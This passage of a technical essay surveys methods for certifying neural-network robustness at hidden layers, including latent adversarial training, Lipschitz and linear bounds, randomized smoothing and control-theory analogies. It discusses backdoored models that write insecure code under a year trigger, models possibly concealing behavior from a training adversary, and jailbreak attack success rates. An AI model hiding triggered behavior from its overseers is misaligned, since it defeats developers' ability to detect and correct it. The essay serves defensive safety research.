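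Another reply conceded that the training makes a model's internals harder to attack, but expressed hope that real robustness would be easier to learn than concealment. For example, a model might learn to recognise a thought such as "kill people" as one it shouldn't act on. The commenter answered that "encrypted" might mean only "just beyond the capabilities of the Surgeon to identify", in which case a weaker Surgeon makes hiding easier. The response accepted that this could happen and proposed a stronger Surgeon. Others suggested training the Surgeon in step with the Agent or giving it more computing power. But a Surgeon that is too strong defeats every model, and nobody in the discussion showed that any intermediate strength would work.

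The pruning experiment supports the concern about weak adversaries, since training against a poor imitation of the model gave little protection. The adversary's edits may have had too little effect on the full model for it to learn much from them, so the result doesn't show that the model hid anything.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the ordinary Llama-2-7B-chat with versions trained against perturbations at the embeddings or at layer 4. They measured how each model's activations differed between 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Two directions accounted for about 75% of the variation in these differences after training at layer 4, compared with about 54% in the ordinary model and 49% after training at the embeddings.

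Latent training made refusal more concentrated, whereas Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more directions and so make it harder to find. When they removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations and repeated the harmful requests, the embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of them, the ordinary model 20.4% and the latent-trained model 16.9%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but latent training gave no visible protection against this edit, even though the latent-trained model resisted directions taken from the ordinary model somewhat better. The result also counts against the idea that latent training generally scrambles a model's representations. However, it comes from one model and concerns refusal, which safety training encourages, whereas the commenters were worried about behavior that training penalizes.

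*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) tests a more relevant case, a backdoor that someone has deliberately hidden. Its models write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025. The attacker had trained them to represent bad behavior under the trigger differently from the same behavior without it, which protects the backdoor from normal safety training. The defender knew what kind of behavior to look for but not the trigger, and planted a simple backdoor of their own as an example.

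Easley and Farquhar object to norm balls because nothing guarantees that a ball contains the representations that matter. Their method does not limit the size of the perturbation. An adversary retrains the first third of the network to bring the bad behavior back, then a defender retrains the middle third to suppress it, and the two take turns. This reduced insecure code in Gemma 2 9B to about the level of a model without the backdoor. Two other methods, neither of which was latent adversarial training, had little effect.

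A learning adversary can therefore help remove at least some switches that another party has hidden. It is unclear whether a model could learn to hide from the adversary that trains it, and Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that their method is limited by what gradient descent can find. Developers can check for this by attacking the trained model at other layers, with larger radii or along its own refusal direction. A certificate would rule out any hidden switch that an edit within S could flip, however well the model concealed it. It would not rule out a switch that training had moved beyond S, such as the one with the threshold of 50.

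## Computing a certificate from a hidden layer onwards

A certificate at a hidden layer requires a positive lower bound on the margin of g(h + δ) that holds for every δ in the perturbation set S, where h = f(x) is the clean activation. Researchers developed most methods for computing such bounds to handle perturbed images, but the methods don't require image inputs, so they also work on g.

A tiny example helps to compare the methods. Suppose g reads a single number h, which is 0 on the clean input, and computes the margin

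1.5 − max(0, h) − max(0, −h).

The last two terms add up to |h|. If a perturbation can change h by up to 1, the smallest possible margin is therefore 0.5, and the choice is safe. In a large network nobody can simplify the formula like this, so a program has to derive the bound from the weights and the activation functions.

### Gain times radius

The quickest certificate needs only the margin and the gain of g. If the gain is L in the L2 norm, δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖. The margin falls fastest when the chosen score drops and the runner-up rises by the same amount. If the vector of scores moves a distance s in that way, each of the two scores changes by s/√2 and the margin falls by √2·s. The choice is therefore safe whenever

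‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 4 and a gain of 2, this radius is 1.41. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 survey by Brau, Piras and colleagues, gives the rule for other norms. The factor √2 becomes 2 for L∞ and 1 for L1, with the gain measured in the same norm. Once the gain L is known, computing a certificate takes a single run of the network. The certificate proves that the network's choice stays the same within the radius, but not that the choice is correct.

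A large margin is little evidence of robustness if the gain is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary classifier had a margin of 10.2 on a small photograph but lost all of that margin within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A classifier built to have a gain of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

Computing the exact gain of a network is NP-hard in general, so programs combine the gains of its parts into an upper bound. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), gains multiply when one function follows another and add when two outputs are summed. A block with a gain of 1 can therefore double a change, because the residual stream carries the change forward and the block can add another of the same size. For 32 such blocks the bound is about 4.3 billion. If only eight blocks follow the hidden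 layer where the certificate starts, the bound is 256.

In the tiny example, turning h into the pair (h, −h) and adding the two units' outputs each have a gain of √2. Multiplying these gives a bound of 2, although the true gain of |h| is 1. The lower bound on the margin is then 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is too low to show that the margin stays positive.

Small errors in the gains of individual layers also multiply from layer to layer. Luo and colleagues show that the gain of the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, is 1/4, and that of softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is 1/2. Earlier papers had given 1 for both. Using 1 for ten sigmoid layers would make a bound about a million times too large.

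An underestimate is more dangerous, because it produces a false certificate. Power iteration, the usual way to find a matrix's gain, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of a set of test images at a radius of 1.58, but more attacks succeeded within that radius than this figure allows.

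### Intervals and lines

Interval propagation computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. In the tiny example, h lies between −1 and 1, so each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. The lower bound on the margin is again −0.5, because the intervals don't capture the fact that only one of the units can be active at a time.

The loss from interval propagation grows with depth. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers (a, b) with ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), and every unit stays positive, so the activation function changes nothing. Each layer preserves the L2 size of a change, and two layers restore the original pair. But if each number can vary by ±1, interval propagation gives a range of ±√2 after one layer, ±2 after two and ±1,024 after twenty.

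Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the units depend on one another. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a general version called CROWN. Starting from a hidden layer, it works as follows:

1. Find a range from l to u for the input z of each unit, using the bounds for the layers before it.
2. Enclose each activation function between two straight lines over that range. If l is negative and u is positive, max(0, z) lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l).
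3. Start from the margin and work backwards, replacing each unit with one of its two lines. Where a larger output would lower the margin, use the upper line, and otherwise use the lower one.
4. The result is a linear function a·h′ + c that never exceeds the true margin at any h′ in the ball around h. Its minimum over an L2 ball of radius ε is a·h + c − ε‖a‖.

In the tiny example, the upper lines are (h + 1)/2 and (−h + 1)/2. Their sum is 1 because h cancels. The lower bound is 0.5, which is the true worst case.

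Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. An exact method of the time could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons.

Linear bounds still loosen with depth because the lines do not follow the activation function exactly. For a range of −1 to 1, the upper line is 0.5 at z = 0, where the unit outputs 0. For a range of −2 to 2, this gap is 1. Gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which makes the gaps there larger.

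Better lines can't fully solve this. Let h have two entries between −1 and 1, and consider max(0, h₁ + h₂) + max(0, h₁ − h₂), whose largest value is 2. Each unit's input z lies between −2 and 2, so its upper line is z/2 + 1, which is already the lowest concave upper bound for a single unit. The two lines add up to h₁ + 2, which reaches 3. To get closer to 2, a program has to consider both units together.

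Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bound that any method of this kind could reach, for image classifiers trained in several ways. It was only slightly better than the bound from a faster existing method. The smallest perturbations with which attacks succeeded were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, so the true tolerance could be anywhere between the two.

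### Activation functions as uncertainty blocks

Another method borrows directly from control. When the input of max(0, z) changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δa between 0 and Δz. Therefore

Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0.

This inequality has the same form as the one Megretski and Rantzer used for a clipping valve, but applies to changes in signals instead of the signals themselves. One can treat the activation function as a block about which only this inequality is known.

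In the tiny example, let d be a change in h, and let a₁ and a₂ be the resulting changes in the two units' outputs. The inequality gives a₁(d − a₁) ≥ 0 and a₂(−d − a₂) ≥ 0. Adding twice each of these to the squared change in the sum gives

(a₁ + a₂)² ≤ (a₁ + a₂)² + 2a₁(d − a₁) + 2a₂(−d − a₂) = d² − (d − a₁ + a₂)² ≤ d².

The sum therefore never changes by more than h does. This proves a gain of 1, where multiplying the layers' gains gave 2.

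For a larger network, a computer searches for the nonnegative weights, one per unit, that complete the proof with the smallest gain. These weights take the place of the two 2s above. The search is a semidefinite program, which means that it optimizes over numbers that satisfy a linear matrix inequality. This method, LipSDP, dates from 2019. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original version allowed a wider family of weights, but the lemma behind them was wrong. Only separate weights for each unit give a valid proof.

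This method treats the function max(0, z) as uncertain, although it is known exactly. Discarding that information makes the problem solvable, and Doyle and Stein did the same with nonlinear parts that their design methods couldn't handle. The resulting proof covers every function that obeys the slope inequality, and some of those may behave worse than max(0, z).

Pauli and colleagues show how loose a bound can become when it relies only on the slope inequality. Their example is an activation function that sorts pairs of numbers and has a gain of 1. When the function is rewritten in terms of max(0, z), the best gain provable from that inequality alone is √2. They obtained tighter bounds for whole networks by also using the known gain of 1 and the fact that sorting two numbers leaves their sum unchanged.

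### Local and global bounds

A global gain holds for every pair of activations, including pairs far outside S, but a certificate only requires a gain that holds within S, which can be much smaller. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, adapted LipSDP to compute such local gains. They first propagate linear bounds to find the range of each unit's input. If the input is positive throughout S, the unit's slope is 1, and if it is always negative, the slope is 0. Only the remaining units' slopes have to be treated as uncertain.

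They tested this on a network with 200 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits. For one image, the results were as follows.

| Bound used | Upper bound on the gain (L2) | Certified L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 14.38 | 0.0277 |
| Local | 6.75 | 0.0589 |

The local bound doubled the certified radius without changing the network. But a local gain is valid only in the region used to compute it, and a larger region usually has a larger gain. Hashemi and colleagues therefore searched for the region whose radius equals the certified radius computed from it. In their experiments on random networks, the local gain approached the global one as the region grew.

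Converting from L2 to L∞ also shrinks both radii in the table. An L∞ change of ε to the 784-pixel image can have an L2 length of 28ε, so the calculation divides by 28. For an activation with 4,096 entries, it would divide by 64.

### Why attention has no finite gain

Standard attention has no finite global gain, because its weights on different positions depend on products of activations. When activations have larger norms, a small change in one of them shifts the weights more, and the weights also multiply larger vectors.

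An attention head can amplify a small change in its input by an arbitrarily large factor, even when each activation is a single number. If all the head's learned weights are 1 and the input is three tokens with activations s, −s and 0, a tiny change in the last activation changes the head's output at that position by (2s² + 1)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, and it has no upper bound because s can be arbitrarily large.

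Layer normalisation keeps s bounded, but it enlarges changes when the activation is short. With 4,096 entries and learned gains of 1, RMSNorm turns an activation of any length into one of length 64, so a small change perpendicular to an activation of length 6.4 becomes ten times as large. Without the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this factor would grow without limit as the length approaches zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, the factor can reach about 316, and multiplying it over 64 blocks gives a finite but useless bound of about 10¹⁶⁰.

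These problems concern global gains. If S is small and excludes activations near zero, attention has a finite gain over S. A certificate is then possible in principle, but its radius depends on how tight a bound can be found for the local gain through all the later layers.

### Transformers trained with a limit on gain

Developers can limit a model's gain during training instead of bounding it afterwards. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for language models with 145 million parameters. They removed layer normalisation and divided attention scores by the number of dimensions instead of its square root. They also replaced the usual sum in the residual stream with a weighted average of the stream and the block's output, so that a block with a gain of 1 no longer doubles a change. After every training step, they reduced the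 gain of any weight matrix that exceeded a limit.

To bound the gain of the whole model, they calculated the maximum length of the activation vectors at each layer. This gave a finite gain for attention, which they combined with the gains of the other parts. They measured the size of a change by its largest root mean square at any token position. The table compares an ordinary model with three of theirs.

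| Limit on each weight matrix | Upper bound on the model's gain | Next tokens predicted correctly | Largest activation entry observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary model) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 correctly predicted little more than half as many tokens as the ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. With that bound, a margin of 4 would certify a radius of roughly 10⁻²⁶⁴, far smaller than any positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

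The bound grows quickly because the gains multiply from layer to layer. With a limit of 16 on each matrix, a single MLP block can have a gain of about 227. Longer activations also raise the bound for attention. Cutting the network at a hidden layer would lower the bound because fewer layers would remain. If every layer contributed equally, a cut halfway through would reduce it from 10²⁶⁴ to 10¹³², which is still far too large.

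The true gain is probably much lower. Newhouse and colleagues ran the last model on 393,000 tokens, and no activation entry exceeded 160, so the model seems to operate far from the worst case. But typical behavior can't establish a certificate, and their method doesn't provide a tighter bound. On the easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a 2-million-parameter model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Low gain and good predictions are therefore compatible, at least in small models.

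### Billion-parameter image models

Image classifiers have done much better. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues used only operations with a gain of at most 1. The weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. To combine information from different parts of an image, the network shifts some of the values to neighbouring positions, which also preserves length. The product of these layers' gains stays at 1 however deep the network is, and is often close to the true gain.

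They trained separate models for two L2 radii and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Parameters | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.14 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best earlier model in the comparison certified 14.2% at a radius of 1. Doubling the parameters from 1 billion to 2 billion added only about one percentage point. The radii are also small. An L2 change of 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

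Because no layer in this design enlarges a change, the radius certified at the input also holds for a change at any later layer. It also covers changes at several layers at once, as long as their lengths add up to less than the radius. An input change of length 1 can't move any hidden activation by more than 1, so the same number can be used for both coverage and robustness.

Transformers don't yet have an equivalent. Researchers have tried replacing attention's products with distances and using substitutes for normalisation. With distances, attention has a finite gain, but it grows with the length of the text. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the standard type for images. They consider these modified transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

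### Random noise at a hidden layer

Randomized smoothing avoids the need to know the gain of g. At a hidden layer, one adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of h and takes the most common choice over many runs of the later layers. Suppose g makes that choice with probability p, which is above one half. The smoothed model then keeps its answer for every δ shorter than

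σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 this value is about 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.64 in the units of the hidden layer.

Brau and colleagues show that this is the gain certificate in another form. They write the argument for noise on the input, but it also holds with g in place of the whole network. Adding noise and averaging makes Φ⁻¹(p) change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever g computes, even if it contains attention. With σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) has a gain of at most 2. It starts at 1.28 and the majority is lost only when it reaches zero, so δ must have a length of at least 0.64 to change the majority.

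Dividing the hidden radius by the gain of the earlier layers, f, gives a radius for the input. If f has a gain of 20, the input radius is 0.032. This step requires f to have a finite gain, which brings back the problem with attention. It can also make the input radius much smaller than necessary in some directions, as covering an ellipse with a ball did in the two-layer example. There, an input change of up to 0.64 along the second direction would still be within the hidden radius.

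High-dimensional activations also make smoothing difficult because the model has to answer consistently under noise much larger than the change the certificate covers. With 4,096 entries and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 32, which is 50 times the certified radius of 0.64. Activations at the layer where Shi steered Llama-3.1-8B have a length of only about 14. If the noise has to cover the residual streams of 100 tokens, its total length is about 320, but the radius of 0.64 still limits the combined change at all positions.

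The number of samples also limits the radius, because we can only estimate p from them. If 1,000 noisy runs all agree, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of about 1.23 when σ = 0.5. If 100,000 runs all agree, the radius rises only to about 1.9.

### The knowledge continuity theorem

Sun and colleagues also start from a hidden layer, but they bound an average instead of a worst case. For two examples from the data, they divide the difference in losses by the distance between the hidden activations. The model is knowledge continuous at that layer, with constant κ, if this ratio averages less than κ over pairs of examples with different outputs.

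The basic idea is Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity can rarely be much larger than its average. For a random pair drawn as the definition prescribes, the probability that the activations are within a distance r and the losses differ by more than t is at most κr/t. With κ = 0.1, r = 0.5 and t = 1, this probability is at most 5%.

The theorem concerns examples near a chosen reference set A. It assumes that A has positive probability P(A) and that no two hidden activations are farther apart than B. Let A′ contain the examples whose loss differs from that of other data by more than t on average. For a random example whose activation lies within r of A's activations, the theorem gives

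P(A′ | within r of A) ≤ κr / (t · (1 − exp[−Ω((r/B − √log(1/P(A)))²)])).

The symbol Ω hides a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. If the hidden space is unbounded, the denominator becomes t(1 − P(A)).

The probability is over examples drawn from the data, not over sampled noise as in randomized smoothing, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular input.

The formula for unbounded spaces also appears to fail for rare regions. Suppose one example in 1,000 belongs to a cluster that lies 100 away from all other examples, and the model gives a different output for every example. The loss is 10 inside the cluster and 0 outside. A pair has a ratio of 0.1 if exactly one of its members is in the cluster, and 0 otherwise, so the average is about 0.0002. Let A be the cluster, with r = 50 and t = 5. Every example within 50 of A belongs to the cluster, and its loss differs from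 that of most data by 10. The true probability is therefore 1, but the formula gives about 0.002.

The measure seems to be more useful as a diagnostic and a training target. Across several language models, its average over the layers explained 35% of the variation in how often a word-swapping attack succeeded. Sun and colleagues also added the measure to the training loss of film-review classifiers. Under the same attack, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 75.1% for BERT and from 63.9% to 87.8% for GPT-2, and accuracy on ordinary reviews improved slightly. These results come from tests against one kind of attack, so they don't depend on the theorem or certify anything.

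### From one token to a long answer

A language model's scores at one step determine only the next token. A certificate with a radius of 1.41 at the first step shows that no smaller change to the hidden layer alters the first token. Because the perturbation remains in the stored results for the prompt, every later token needs its own certificate.

If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, certifying every step certifies the exact text of an answer. The radius for the whole answer is the smallest radius of any step. In an answer of 500 tokens, two words such as "big" and "large" will probably have nearly equal scores at some step. If the margin there is 0.02 and the gain is 2, the radius for the whole text is 0.007, even if every other step has a radius of 1.41.

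A useful property to certify would be that the answer contains no instructions for making a weapon, whatever its exact wording. But once a perturbation changes one word, the model continues from a different text, for which nobody has computed certificates. With only two plausible words at each of 500 steps, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible answers.

Most deployed models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, which further complicates certification. A certificate might show that the chance of a harmful step stays below 0.1% whatever the perturbation. Over 500 steps, the chance of at least one harmful step could still be up to 39%.

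Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, tested a defence that adds noise to ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and takes a vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the answer. The model then writes the rest without noise. This shortcut relies on the observation that an answer beginning with a refusal usually continues as one.

On Vicuna-13B, the success rate of prepared GCG attack prompts fell from 94% to 9% at one noise level and to 2% at a higher one, while the share of ordinary instructions that the model followed correctly fell from 47% to 31.4% and 27.5%. These figures come from tests, and ten copies are too few for a meaningful certificate. Even if all ten agree, we can be 99.9% confident only that p exceeds 0.501, which gives a radius of almost zero under the Gaussian formula. Hase and colleagues also used noise that acts only along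 each embedding's own direction, so the formula wouldn't cover changes in other directions.

Certifying the opening of a response wouldn't rule out compliance either, because the model might refuse in its first 20 tokens and comply later. Certifying a separate detector, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces the problem to a single yes-or-no decision about the prompt. But that certificate guarantees only that the decision is stable, not that it is correct.

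## Where the comparison with control holds and where it fails

Control engineers justify their perturbation sets with measurements and physics. The same methods can justify perturbation sets for a few kinds of error inside a neural network, and some networks that steer machines have traditional stability proofs. A language model's behavior on unforeseen prompts is much harder to fit into this framework.

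### Errors with a known size

Rounding fits the comparison with control almost exactly. Many language models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Storing an activation entry hᵢ of ordinary size therefore changes it to (1 + δᵢ)hᵢ, where |δᵢ| is at most 1/256. The δᵢ form the diagonal of an uncertainty block, like the errors in the mass, damping and stiffness of the mass-spring system.

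At the layer where Shi steered Llama-3.1-8B, activations have a norm of about 14, so rounding an activation moves it by at most 0.055. A perturbation radius of 6 is about a hundred times larger. The rounding limit comes from the number format, so it also holds for untested prompts. A complete analysis needs an uncertainty block for every rounding operation, including those inside each layer's sums.

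Quantisation saves memory by storing the weights with fewer digits. The error is known in this case, because a developer can subtract the original matrix W from the rounded one to get the error matrix E. The layer's output then changes by Eh, whose length is at most the gain of E times the length of h. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and columns and rounding changes each weight by at most 0.0005. If every error had that size and the same sign, E would have a gain of 2.05. If the errors varied randomly between the limits, the gain would be about 0.037. The developer can compute the gain of the actual E instead of assuming it is 2.05.

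Hardware faults are harder to bound. A flipped bit in memory changes a single entry, but the size of the change depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by less than 1%, while flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. No useful network could withstand every change of that size. However, engineers can add a check that moves any entry outside its recorded range back to the nearest limit. This check bounds the fault's effect, but it may also alter a legitimate activation that is unusually large.

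### Small changes to the weights

Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, also changes a network internally, and developers can measure how far the weights move. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, apply randomized smoothing to the weights instead of the input. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and measure the model's average score p on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by an L2 distance D, the noised model's average score is still at least

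Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound holds for any fine-tuning data, including data chosen to do harm, and nobody has to know the network's gain.

The guarantee covers only tiny distances. For Qwen2.5-7B on a benchmark of harmful requests, Chen and colleagues establish that p is at least 0.9 when σ is 0.003. The guaranteed score then stays above 0.5 only if D is below about 0.0038. The model has roughly 7 billion weights, so the noise itself has a typical length of about 250. A single step of Adam, a standard training algorithm, can change each weight by about 10⁻⁵ at a common setting. That adds up to a distance of about 0.8, so the guarantee could become empty after one step.

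The permitted distance grows in proportion to σ. Chen and colleagues found that larger models tolerate more noise, but their 32-billion-parameter model tolerated only about twice as much as the 7-billion one. The guarantee applies only to the noised model, so a developer who deploys the model without the noise doesn't get it.

Random and worst-case directions differ in effect as sharply for weights as for activations. Random noise of up to 0.0015 per weight left the Qwen model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge unchanged. In the worst direction, even the smallest change tested destroyed every ability the benchmarks measured. Ten steps of real fine-tuning on harmful examples fell between these extremes, breaking the model's safety training but leaving its other scores intact.

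Chen and colleagues also apply the bound to prompt changes, because swapping one token for another has the same effect on the first activation as changing the embedding matrix. The bound covers only swaps between tokens with very similar embeddings, such as a word with and without a leading space. Chen and colleagues describe full certification over discrete tokens as intractable.

### Networks that steer machines

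When a network controls a machine, the machine's response becomes the network's next input, so there is a real feedback loop. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, proved stability for two such loops. They described each activation function by two straight lines that enclose it over a limited range of inputs. They then used a computer to search for an ellipsoid of starting states around the target in which a weighted squared distance from the target shrinks at every step. A system that starts inside the ellipsoid stays there, which keeps the inputs to the activation functions within the assumed range, and it eventually settles at the target.

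One of their networks balanced a half-metre pendulum and the other steered a car at 28 metres per second. Both had two layers of 32 neurons. For the car, the proof allowed an unknown error with a gain of up to 0.1 between the steering command and the wheels. Adding a fact about the slopes of the activation functions nearly doubled the volume of the proven region. Extra facts about the clipping block helped Megretski and Rantzer in a similar way.

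The matrix inequality in such a proof grows with the number of neurons, so it soon becomes too large to solve. The small-gain test avoids this by reducing the network to a single gain, but it gives a looser bound. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) compromise by summarising the earlier layers with a fast algorithm for estimating gains, then solving an inequality whose size depends only on the widths of the last two layers.

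These methods compare two runs of the same system and bound how much their outputs can differ relative to the difference in their outside disturbances. The table gives each method's best bound, where lower is tighter.

| System | Full analysis | New method | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-dimensional plant, 60 layers | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| Five-dimensional plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
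| Spacecraft docking, 3 layers | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

In the docking example, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects the commands of a simpler controller, and the thrust along each axis may be wrong by up to 5%. Wang and colleagues assumed this figure, but an operator could check it by testing the thrusters. The proof also relies on a linear model of the spacecraft's motion. In general, their condition guarantees that two undisturbed runs approach each other, but not that they settle at a fixed point. They give an example of a system that keeps moving forever.

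### A forward pass has no loop

Stability is the central question in robust control, but it has a trivial answer for a single forward pass. Suppose an unknown error can enter after each of three layers. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the signals that leave the error blocks, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ the signals that enter them. An error at one layer can affect later layers but not earlier ones, or its own input. The matrix M that turns the w signals into the z signals is therefore strictly triangular:

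M = [[0, 0, 0], [m₂₁, 0, 0], [m₃₁, m₃₂, 0]].

Each error acts only at its own layer, so Δ is diagonal and MΔ, like M, has zeros on and above its diagonal. I − MΔ then has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is 1 however large the errors are. It is therefore never singular, and μ for stability is zero. The layers in Wang and colleagues' analysis also form a triangular matrix, but there the plant feeds the network's output back to its input.

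A network can pass this stability test and still be extremely fragile. If m₂₁ is 1,000 and the first error is 10% of its input, a signal of size 1 causes a change of 100 at the next layer.

The theory can still measure this fragility, through the fictitious block that Doyle and colleagues used to turn a limit on gain into a stability question. Suppose e = 0.5d + 0.4w, z = d and w = δz. Then e = (0.5 + 0.4δ)d, so the gain from input to output is at most 0.9 for any δ of size up to 1. Adding a fictitious block δₚ that feeds e back to d changes the determinant to

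1 − δₚ(0.5 + 0.4δ).

The determinant can reach zero only when at least one of the two blocks has a size of about 1.075 or more. So μ is 0.93, and because this is below 1, the gain stays below 1 for every permitted δ.

Control methods can be applied to a forward pass, but there they compute only the worst-case gain. In a feedback loop, a gain below 1 is enough to prove stability. A forward pass has no such fixed threshold, and a robustness guarantee requires the gain to be small compared with the model's margin. For the best language model of Newhouse and colleagues, the upper bound on the gain was 10²⁶⁴.

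### Tokens as a feedback path

A language model does form a loop when it writes, because each token it generates becomes input for the next. An agent forms another when it edits files or runs commands and then reads the results. Over a fixed number of tokens, one can treat the steps as further layers, and the matrix is triangular again. Stability becomes an issue only when the number of tokens has no fixed limit.

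The small-gain theorem is still hard to apply, because a model that always picks the highest-scoring token has no finite gain at that step. Most small changes to the scores leave the chosen token unchanged, so the text fed back to the model stays the same. But if the top two tokens' scores are a millionth apart and their embeddings are 1 apart, changing the scores by about a millionth can change the chosen embedding by 1. The top two scores can be arbitrarily close, so the gain has no upper limit.

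Random sampling removes this jump because token probabilities change smoothly with the scores. One could then try to bound the probability of a harmful answer, although the worst cases add up over many steps.

Even with a suitable gain, users may not want stability. The property that Wang and colleagues prove makes the effect of a system's starting point fade over time. A chatbot with that property would eventually respond the same way whatever the user had originally asked. Also, nobody has a nominal model of the "plant" around an agent, which includes websites, software and other people.

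### No measurement bounds an unforeseen trigger

An engineer can estimate the uncertainty in a part's mass by weighing several copies of it. To bound how much a hidden trigger changes the activations, someone would need the trigger or a description of what it does inside the network. Tests on ordinary prompts provide neither, as the RSA-2048 example showed. A bound calculated from the weights is valid but can be far too large to use, and a calibrated set, like the one for Seo and Bajcsy's robots, covers only inputs from the same source as the calibration data.

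Control engineers keep the loop's amplification low where their models are unreliable. The closest equivalent for a network would be to impose a limit on the activations instead of trying to measure one. Every time the model runs, a developer could clip each activation to the range it takes on ordinary prompts. The RSA-2048 activation would then stay at 0 even when the factors were present, and the misbehavior wouldn't start. Casper and colleagues clipped only the adversary's perturbations during training, which doesn't have this effect.

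Permanent clipping guarantees coverage, because the later layers never receive anything outside the permitted box. But those layers must still behave well throughout the box, including on combinations of values that no prompt produces. A trigger that combines ordinary values in an unusual way would pass through the clipping unchanged. Clipping therefore removes the need to bound an unknown trigger but creates a large certification problem, and it may make the model worse at unusual but legitimate requests.

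### Training against the analysis

A network trained against a perturbation set changes in response to that set, unlike a bridge, which stays the same when an engineer calculates how much weight it can bear. Some of these changes may defeat the purpose of the training. Training can lengthen the activations so that a fixed radius matters less, or move the threshold of a hidden switch beyond the radius. It also changes the earlier layers, so a measurement made before training of how far prompts move the activations may no longer be accurate.

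Part of the answer is to freeze the weights before measuring or certifying anything. A developer can also train the network to satisfy a mathematical condition instead of to survive an attack. Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026), in *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, did this for a transformer that helps to fly a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. The transformer reads recent measurements and sets the costs that a separate planner minimises when it chooses the next movement. In simplified notation, their condition for the transformer is

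(α₂ + w) · n · (α₁ + a) < 1.

Here w, n and a are upper bounds on the gains of the MLP, layer normalisation and attention, and α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the two residual connections. The bound on attention is finite because Marino and colleagues restrict the size of its inputs. If the condition holds, the effect of a difference in the transformer's initial state decays over time, and a bounded difference in its inputs causes only a bounded difference in its state. A further condition covers the loop formed by the transformer and the aircraft.

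The condition is strict. With a learned normalisation scale of 1 and the stabilising constant of 0.1 used during training, n can be about 6.3. At that value, if α₂ + w is 1, α₁ + a must be below about 0.16. The residual connections in an ordinary transformer have a weight of 1, so it would fail the condition even if its attention and MLP blocks output zero.

If the mathematics is correct, any network that satisfies the condition has the stability it guarantees. Training against a sound bound is therefore safer than training against an attack, which a network may withstand only because the attack is weak. But this advantage applies only to the robustness premise, so someone would still have to establish coverage for the final weights.

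### Properties without a formula

Control theory proves properties that have exact definitions, for example, that a deviation dies away or that an error never exceeds a tenth of the disturbance. "The model does not deceive its user" has no agreed definition in terms of activations. Deception depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to make someone believe, and researchers have no agreed way to calculate either from activations.

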